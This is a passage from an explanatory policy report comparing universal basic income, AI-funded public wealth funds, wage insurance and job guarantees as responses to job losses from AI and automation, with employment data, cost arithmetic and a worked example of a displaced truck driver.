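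Displaced workers also differ from people who choose to cut their hours. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and others without paid work. It finds that losing a job involuntarily harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income can explain, sometimes for years, whereas people who retire by choice generally do well. It concludes that payments such as UBI are valuable but "highly insufficient" by themselves. Nathan was glad to have more time with his son, but a driver whose job had disappeared might feel differently about the extra time, even with the same $1,000 a month.

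A proper test would be expensive. Paying $12,000 a year to 5,000 adults in a single town would cost $600 million over ten years, more than the combined payments of all 122 pilots counted by the American Enterprise Institute. One town would not be enough, because a new warehouse or a factory closure could affect its economy for reasons unrelated to the payment. Researchers would need several towns that received the money and several similar ones that did not, all chosen before the jobs disappeared.

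## Office automation and payments funded from AI profits

Since 2025 the debate about UBI has shifted from truck drivers toward office workers. American payroll records show that employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of others their age, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. But total employment has grown since 2022 and unemployment is low, so mass job loss has not begun. Several heads of AI companies, and politicians in the United States, Germany and Britain, have discussed paying people out of AI profits. Such payments would be small unless AI companies became far more valuable.

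### From drivers to office workers

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). A blog post that month, *UBI* (2025), concluded that Andrew Yang had simply made his case "a little too early".

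In 2003, Autor and colleagues already classed clerical record-keeping as routine work. Answering customer complaints was harder to automate, because customers describe the same problem in so many ways that nobody could write a rule for each. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, don't need such rules. A support system built on one can read a message, look up the order, apply the refund policy and write a reply. Such models can also copy invoices into a company's accounts, or write and test a small piece of software that a senior programmer has described.

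Office software can spread faster than driverless trucks because nobody has to build a vehicle or get a state permit. But companies may need years to reorganise around it, as AT&T did with dial switching, and people have to check its output. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Lichtenberg, expects more supervision and verification around a smaller core of tasks.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

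The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen update a study they published in August 2025. They classify occupations by exposure, or roughly how many of their tasks AI could greatly speed up. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

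The 19 percent is a relative figure. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the more exposed occupations had 89 in June 2026 and the less exposed occupations had 110. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and that base pay had changed little. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers' employment fell in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

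It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. The gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They found a gap of about 16 percent in government records of employment by industry and about 12 percent in a household survey. Weighting the survey data differently reduced the second figure to 2 percent, which could be due to chance. They also found gaps of 15 to 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before ChatGPT, so employers may stop hiring beginners in these jobs whenever business is weak. In those recessions,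 however, exposed jobs also shrank for older workers, which did not clearly happen this time.

### Why unemployment has not risen

A drop in hiring can do a lot of harm without raising unemployment much. Suppose companies lay nobody off but stop offering 100,000 junior office jobs. Of the graduates who would have taken them, 60,000 work in shops and restaurants instead, 25,000 go back to university and 15,000 look for work. Only those 15,000 count as unemployed, and they add less than 0.01 percentage points to the national rate.

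The national figures, including November's 4 percent unemployment rate, are consistent with both this kind of harm and very little harm. November's small fall in jobs followed a gain of 165,000 in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), so a single month's change is weak evidence about AI's effect. Brookings reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from such jobs. The lab's analysis of October 2026 still found no clear effect, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

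*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the group most likely to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study included those who wanted a job but were not searching. This is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but it does not show whether graduates got the kind of job they had trained for.

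Freelancers are easy to miss in these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs there had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.

In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall is jobs that were never added. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

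### The reasons employers give

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 of these, or 21 percent, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November alone they attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) notes that consumer-goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

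These cuts are planned, and some will take years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Some of the announced cuts may be "AI washing", in which employers blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. Employers attribute an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI, while Lichtenberg reports 1.6 million layoffs across the economy in September. Even if every employer's explanation were true, AI would account for only about 1 percent of layoffs.

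| Measure | Latest figure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Young workers in exposed occupations 19 percent behind, June 2026 | Which ages and occupations are losing ground | How much of the gap AI caused |
| Unemployment rate | 4 percent, November 2026 | How many people are looking for work | How many stopped looking or took a worse job |
| Layoffs | 1.6 million, September 2026 | Whether companies are dismissing more people | How many posts companies left unfilled |
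| Announced cuts attributed to AI | 142,393, January to November 2026 | Which employers publicly blame AI | Whether AI was the real reason |

The low layoff figures may not last. Goldman Sachs economists quoted by Lichtenberg expect larger effects after 2027 and estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. They note that routine jobs disappeared mostly during recessions and did not come back afterwards. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, however, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects painful changes for many workers over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

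So far, AI seems to have spared experienced office workers and made it harder for beginners to get in. Dial switching had the opposite effect on telephone operators, hurting women who already had the job, while those who came later mostly found other work. The difficulty for beginners strengthens one argument for a universal payment. The economist Ioana Marinescu points out in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) that unemployment insurance depends on a record of past work, which many young people don't have. A UBI would reach them, though it would not give them the experience they need for a better job.

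### What AI leaders and politicians have proposed

Amodei supports a UBI only under certain conditions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". A UBI is one form it could take, and taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. Until then he prefers measures that keep people in work. He had earlier suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own. (A token is a small piece of text, and AI companies often charge by the token.)

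Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, links the response to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5 percent, the government would fund training, help people change occupation and expand investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies.
- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and might encourage companies to automate more gradually.
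- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and might introduce a basic income or a public investment fund.

Unemployment is a poor trigger for payments meant to address the harm visible so far, because people can lose a route into good work without becoming unemployed. Anthropic partly allows for this by telling governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income too. Amodei's condition that the loss be permanent is harder to apply. As the economic models showed, a temporary and a lasting fall in demand for labour can look the same for years, so a government that waited for proof that the loss was permanent would start paying late.

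Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose non-profit ran the largest American cash trial, has moved away from supporting cash payments alone. He said in an April 2026 interview that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", Weeks reports. He now favours collective ownership of shares or of "compute", the computing capacity that runs AI. OpenAI's policy paper of the same month proposed taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund partly seeded by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Semafor describes a version in which companies donate shares and the fund pays the returns directly to citizens, like Alaska's oil fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold a stake in AI companies and use it to pay people $1,000 a year, Fortune reports.

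Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years and says there will be no need to save money. Rogelberg notes that Musk has said little else about it. He has given no amount or source of funding, so it is a prediction of abundance rather than a policy. If "high" meant $50,000 a year, paying it to each of the 236 million adult American citizens would cost $11.8 trillion a year, more than a third of current US GDP.

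European politicians have been more tentative. At a government summit on November 2, 2026, a journalist asked the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whether AI would make a basic income necessary. Merz said he saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). This is well short of support, but his party has usually rejected the idea outright. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had gone further in October, saying he wanted to keep examining the idea, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026).

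Rogelberg reports that in January 2026 Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, called for "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong retraining. He had previously suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. But he was talking about cushioning the decline of particular industries, and a payment only to their workers would not be universal.

### Who pays an AI tax

"AI tax" can refer to several taxes that fall on different people. Suppose a company pays a support worker $3 for each customer reply, and an AI supplier offers to do it for 10 cents. A 10 percent token tax adds one cent to that price. The company still saves $2.89 per reply, so it automates. If the worker had paid income tax at 20 percent, the government loses 60 cents of income tax on each reply and collects one cent of token tax.

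Most of the gain in this example goes to the company that uses the AI, or to its customers if it cuts prices. A tax on AI suppliers alone would miss that gain, and so would a fund that owned only their shares. A profits tax on all companies would capture more of it. Marinescu sees a further benefit in taxing companies that gain from AI, because the tax would slow adoption and give workers time to find other jobs. It would slow adoption only if it were large compared with the saving from AI, and in this example it is not.

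Much of Germany's social insurance depends on contributions from wages, so automation threatens its funding. But German experts interviewed by Kipper (2026) in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* warned that an AI tax would fail to address the real cause of the system's problems, threaten medium-sized firms and make the country less competitive.

Taxes also differ in how easily companies can avoid them by moving profits abroad. As Wossnig's simulations showed, a country that imports AI has trouble taxing the foreign supplier's profit. It could more easily charge the buyer a token tax, which the buyer cannot avoid by switching to a supplier in another country. A country can tax its own residents' capital gains wherever the company is based, but usually cannot tax those of foreign shareholders.

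Neither approach helps if the work was done for customers abroad. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) highlights the risk to call-centre and outsourcing workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software running in Texas, the Philippines loses the wages and has no sale or profit to tax. An American fund that paid only American citizens would give the displaced workers nothing.

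### How large a public wealth fund would have to be

If AI companies donate new shares to a fund, their existing shareholders pay. In a company worth $1,000 with 100 shares, each share is worth $10. If the company gives the fund 10 new shares, it is still worth $1,000, but each share is worth $9.09. If the government buys the shares instead, taxpayers pay.

Unlike a national profits tax, a fund that owns part of a parent company benefits from the company's profits wherever they are booked. But the fund gets nothing from a rival founded abroad, and companies can choose not to pay dividends. A voluntary scheme also depends on what companies agree to give.

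Let *n* be the number of recipients, *B* the yearly payment to each and *r* the fund's yearly return after inflation. A fund that pays out only its return needs to hold

*F* = *nB*/*r*.

For $1,000 a month to 236 million adult citizens, *nB* is the same $2.8 trillion a year as Yang's dividend.

| Return after inflation | Fund per recipient | Total fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $400,000 | $94 trillion |
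| 4 percent | $300,000 | $71 trillion |
| 5 percent | $240,000 | $57 trillion |

These payments keep up with prices but not with average incomes. If they also had to grow by 2 percent a year, the fund could spend only the part of its return above 2 percent. At a 4 percent return, it would have to be twice as large, about $142 trillion.

Donations could pay for only a small part of this. If all AI companies together were worth $10 trillion and gave the public a tenth of their shares, a 4 percent return would pay each adult citizen about $170 a year. The economist Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, mentions a fund that owns half of all AI shares. That would pay about $850 a year, close to what Sanders wants.

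A government that put $500 billion a year into a fund earning 4 percent would need about 48 years to reach $71 trillion. A tax could fund payments in its first year, but raising $2.8 trillion from a 50 percent tax on profits would require $5.7 trillion of profits, more than all American companies combined earned in 2025.

Both approaches could therefore pay $1,000 a month only if AI made its owners enormously richer. This fits Amodei's conditional case, since profits that large are most likely if machines take over much of the work. A fund would then grow automatically, but it would shrink whenever AI shares fell.

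### Does cash leave power unchanged?

One objection to UBI is that it gives people money but leaves the same people owning the machines and making decisions about them. Stockwood worries that AI will enrich a small elite "because they control the capital and the technologies". Recipients would also depend on later governments to keep paying. Marinescu fears that once the winners from AI are known, they will ask why they should pay for other people's problems.

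Owning shares through a fund might not solve this. If the public holds a tenth of a company, the other shareholders can outvote it, and a citizen who cannot sell or vote the fund's shares has little more control than someone receiving cash. A legislature could cut the fund's dividend just as it could cut a UBI. Owning half the shares would give real control to whoever ran the fund, probably the government. A government that relied on AI dividends might also hesitate to regulate the companies or break up a monopoly. Heavy reliance on a profits tax would create a similar conflict.

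Some plans would make people depend directly on companies. Amodei suggested in January 2026 that rich companies might one day pay employees long after their work stopped being valuable, according to Fortune (2026). People who had never worked for such a company would get nothing. Weeks argues that private schemes risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

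Supporters of cash can reply, as Andy Stern argued in 2016, that it gives workers some power because they can refuse a bad job or afford to strike. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not get better jobs, which offers little support for the claim about refusing bad ones. The argument also fails if machines can do all the work, because a strike then costs the employer nothing. People would then have to rely on their votes, which is a reason to settle the taxes or the public's shares before anyone knows who the winners will be.

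Reich hopes that AI leaders will support redistribution because they need customers who can afford their products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model suggests that this motive is weak, because when a company automates jobs, most of the resulting loss in sales falls on its rivals.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to preserve workers' power by keeping their labor in demand. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. If such a job cost $48,000 a year, the same money would pay four people $12,000 each. But the job would provide a full wage and work experience, and a young person shut out of office work needs the experience as much as the money.

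## Wage insurance and other help aimed at displaced workers

The main alternative to a UBI is a scheme that pays only people who lose work, ideally for as long as the loss lasts. The United States ran a limited version for 60 years to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. One part of it, wage insurance, got people aged about 50 back to work roughly three months sooner and seems to have saved the government money. But wage insurance pays nothing to a person who never finds another job, and a driver in that position would be far better off with a UBI of $1,000 a month.

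### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and thought workers injured by foreign competition should not bear "the full brunt of the impact". Laid-off workers or their representatives petitioned the government. If an investigator agreed that imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs, everyone displaced from that plant qualified. In the programme's later form, they could get free retraining and up to three years of unemployment benefit while they trained.

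The government received 26 applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance in the programme's first six years and approved none, according to Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and by 1980 officials were approving 81 percent of claims. Under the Reagan administration the rate fell below 15 percent, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed. Congress let it lapse in 2022, so it now serves only people approved before then.

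Between 2009 and 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each. The aid was generous but reached very few people. By comparison, 3.3 million Americans lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 alone.

### Wage insurance and the age limit of 50

From 2009, workers aged 50 or older who were approved for TAA could choose wage insurance instead of retraining. For most of the following years, it paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

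Ordinary unemployment benefits stop when a job begins, which makes a low-paid job less attractive. Suppose a person who used to earn $50,000 a year receives benefits at a rate of $20,000 a year and is offered a job at $30,000. Taking the job would raise their annual income by $10,000. With wage insurance that covers half of the $20,000 pay cut, it would raise their income by $20,000. But people may settle for a bad job and still be in it when the payments end.

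*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to estimate the effects of wage insurance. Workers who lose a job at 51 are much like those who lose one at 48, but only the older workers could claim wage insurance straight away. The study uses government earnings records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose TAA petitions the government had refused. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. For example, if employment rises by 8 percentage points at the age limit in the approved group and falls by 4 points in the refused group, the estimated effect of wage insurance is 8 − (−4) = 12 points.

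The share of people in work was 8 to 17 percentage points higher during the first two years after the layoff. The gap disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but the extra earnings from the early years remained.

| Outcome over four years | Workers just under 50 | Effect of being eligible for wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| First spell out of work | 5.9 quarters | 1 quarter shorter |
| Found any job | 80% | No clear change |
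| Starting pay in the new job, compared with old pay | 62% | No clear change |
| Moved to a different industry | 69% | No clear change |
| Total earnings, without the insurance payments | $68,630 | +$18,260 |

About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from more time in work. The fear that workers would settle for bad jobs did not come true, perhaps because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so a worwho returns early may be less choosy and still end up with the same pay. Supporters had also hoped that wage insurance would help people move into growing industries, but there was no sign that it did.

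The program left the government about $7,700 better off per eligible worker. Payments averaged roughly $2,970 per eligible worker, counting those who never claimed, and administration cost another $149. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker, slightly more than half of it from paying less unemployment benefit and the rest from taxes on higher earnings.

These workers resemble long-haul drivers more closely than the recipients in the recent cash trials do. They were older than the average displaced worker, had spent longer with their employers and had less education. But the result may not hold in a much larger programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants were. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, warns that if most applicants came with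 a subsidy, employers could offer lower wages and keep part of the benefit. Some of those who returned to work early may also have taken jobs that other people would have got.

Trials elsewhere were less encouraging. A Canadian scheme covered 75 percent of the pay gap but had only modest effects, and a German one attracted few people. Both had rules that excluded some workers. The Canadian scheme, for instance, required participants to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and more than 30 percent of the eligible Americans who found jobs took longer than that.

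### Retraining

The workers just under 50 could still get retraining and extended benefits, so part of the early employment gap may reflect time they spent in class. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance and TAA training may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

Economists can compare such programmes by their value for public money. Let *W* be what the help is worth to recipients, *E* what the government spends and *C* what it gets back in taxes and lower benefits. The ratio is

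*W*/(*E* − *C*).

Hyman and colleagues cite an estimate that TAA training was worth $2.70 to workers for each dollar of net public cost. Estimates for unemployment insurance are mostly between $0.40 and $1, and many studies of other training for adults find only modest benefits for the cost. The ratio isn't meaningful for wage insurance, because its net public cost is negative.

Training suits younger workers better. Suppose a course costs $20,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $2,000 a year. A driver of 35 has plenty of time to earn the money back, but a driver of 58 would not do so until age 68.

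Short programmes may achieve little at any age. *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022), a study of Germany, found that short programmes for jobseekers did not raise employment, but that subsidising jobseekers' wages did. When the share of jobseekers in subsidised work rose by 10 percentage points, the share of people in unsubsidised work eventually rose by 2.9 points.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. TAA did fail most of the workers it was meant for, mainly because it didn't reach them. Leibenluft notes that recent studies find it helped its participants more than people had thought. The worry about idleness applies more to long unemployment benefits than to wage insurance, which pays only people who are working.

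### Proposals from 2026

The economist Robert Litan has been proposing forms of wage insurance since the 1980s. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents a costed plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. A national scheme he helped design about 20 years earlier would have covered half of a displaced full-time worker's pay cut, up to $10,000 a year for two years, whatever the cause of the layoff. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* put the cost of that scheme at roughly $3.5 billion a year, or $25 for each American worker. This gives some idea of what wage insurance costs in ordinary times, but a wave of layoffs would raise the cost.

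Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) gives a payment limit of $200 a week. A worker whose pay fell from $800 a week to $400 would have received the full $200.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation that supports a stronger safety net, drew lessons from TAA. Leibenluft, writing for the centre, calls for funding that matches the scale of the layoffs, quick approval, and freedom for workers to choose their next step. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published later that year, argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will eliminate does not justify waiting. The centre has also described a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for unemployed people who don't qualify for regular unemployment benefits.

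*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. That could suit truckers, who have little chance of negotiating an income guarantee like the dockworkers'.

Other proposals offer work instead of money. In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, with locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Such a resolution states a goal but does not set up or fund a programme. Representative Greg Casar had already called for mass public employment funded by taxes on AI, in The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* (2026). Edwards (2026) suggests the smaller step of letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps through an expanded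 AmeriCorps (a national service programme).

Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, nearly 90 percent of a heavy-truck driver's median wage. Of the cash schemes discussed so far, only the dockworkers' guarantee comes close. The median light-truck driver, however, earns only $21.57 an hour, so a $25 job open to anyone would attract many people who had not been displaced, unless their employers raised wages to keep them. Supporters may welcome that, but it would make the guarantee a much bigger program than one limited to displaced workers. Wages alone would cost $52 billion a year for every million people who joined.

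### Who would miss out

Advocates of a universal payment can cite TAA as a warning about making workers prove why they lost their jobs. Its investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Identifying the cause of job losses in trucking would be at least as difficult. Suppose a carrier with no driverless trucks loses a contract to a rival that has them, in a year when freight is also weak, and lays off 30 drivers. Some of them probably lost their jobs because of automation, but nobody could say which.

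A government can avoid this problem without paying everyone if it helps displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for better support for people who lose a job "for any reason", and the older Brookings plan would have worked the same way. The difficulty of proving that automation caused a job loss is therefore a strong objection to funds reserved for victims of automation, but it gives little reason to adopt a UBI.

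Employers' payroll taxes fund unemployment insurance, so it usually excludes the self-employed, including owner-operators and ride-hailing drivers. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed Americans at 16.5 million in 2025. Even people who should qualify may not claim benefits. In 2026, claims did not rise along with unemployment, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

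During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 percent. The share varied by state, from 90 percent in California to 25 percent in Florida. A jobseeker's allowance could make some of this coverage permanent. It still would not help ride-hailing drivers who keep working but lose trips to robotaxis.

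Young people with less than about 12 months of earnings generally cannot get unemployment benefit, and those with no old wage to compare with a new one cannot get wage insurance. A jobseeker's allowance would support a graduate who is looking for a first job, but not one who has given up on office work and taken a job in a café. A UBI would reach both graduates, as would a job guarantee.

Benefits can also run out before earnings recover. Unemployment benefits last 26 weeks in most states and TAA's wage insurance lasted two years, but displaced workers in Pennsylvania still earned about 25 percent less than expected six years after losing their jobs. Whether a government should pay for longer depends on how long jobs remain scarce. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) recommends insurance that encourages people back to work if AI causes only a brief rise in unemployment, and an income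 guarantee if it causes large and lasting joblessness. A benefit that discourages work does less harm when there are few jobs to return to.

### One driver under four schemes

Suppose a long-haul driver aged 52 loses a job that paid $58,600, the median for heavy-truck drivers. In the first case, the driver finds a job after a year at 70 percent of the old wage, or $41,020, and keeps it. That is somewhat better than the workers in Hyman and colleagues' study managed at first. In the second case, the driver finds no work for ten years. The four schemes are:

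- **Unemployment benefit:** $5,031 a quarter, an average that Hyman and colleagues use, for 26 weeks.
- **Wage insurance:** TAA's old terms, assuming the driver could get approval.
- **Negative income tax:** 20 percent of the amount by which earnings fall short of $60,000, as in Mankiw's example.
- **UBI:** $1,000 a month.

TAA's two-year period began when a worker found a job or used up their unemployment benefits, whichever came first. This driver's benefits end after six months, so only 18 months of wage insurance remain when the new job starts. Half of the $17,580 pay cut is $8,790 a year, or $13,185 over 18 months, but the limit reduces the total payment to $10,000.

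| | New job after a year: first three years | New job after a year: ten years | No new job: ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $93,760 | $216,820 | $586,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | $10,062 | $10,062 | $10,062 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Negative income tax | $19,592 | $46,164 | $120,000 |
| UBI, before tax | $36,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| UBI, after a 20 percent tax on earnings | $19,592 | $46,164 | $120,000 |

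If the driver finds a new job, the UBI pays the most, but only before tax. Once the driver is working again, the 20 percent tax takes back $8,204 a year, so the UBI is worth the same as the negative income tax, as in Mankiw's example. A driver could also draw unemployment benefit first and wage insurance afterwards, which together pay $20,062 over the first three years, slightly more than the UBI after tax. In a state that replaced half of the old wage for 26 weeks, unemployment benefit would be $14,650, and the two schemes together would pay clearly more than the UBI after tax.

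After that, the driver gets no more targeted help because wage insurance has a time limit, while the UBI is still worth $3,796 a year. If wage insurance lasted as long as the pay cut, it would pay $79,110 over the nine years of work. With unemployment benefit, the total would be $89,172, nearly twice what the UBI provides after tax.

If the driver never works again, wage insurance pays nothing, however long it lasts. The UBI and the negative income tax each pay $120,000 over the ten years, about 12 times as much as unemployment benefit but only a fifth of the lost wages. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour would pay $520,000, if the driver were healthy enough to do it. About a fifth of the workers just under 50 in Hyman and colleagues' study found no job within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance did not clearly change that share.

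An owner-operator would usually receive no unemployment benefit and would struggle to show what "old wage" a wage insurance scheme should use. A UBI or negative income tax could easily be the only help available to that driver.

Health insurance could change all of these comparisons. Edwards points out that workers who keep their former employer's plan must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. For a family, that can cost more than $1,000 a month.

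The targeted schemes cost far less than a basic income because so few people qualify. In the earlier five-year rollout, 280,000 drivers lose their jobs. Giving each of them unemployment benefit and the long-lasting version of wage insurance would cost about $25 billion over ten years if they all found work at 70 percent of their old pay. Yang's dividend would have cost $2.8 trillion gross every year. The savings shrink as more people lose work for good. If half of all adult citizens needed $12,000 a year, paying only them would still cost $1.4 trillion, and the government would have to keep checking who qualified.
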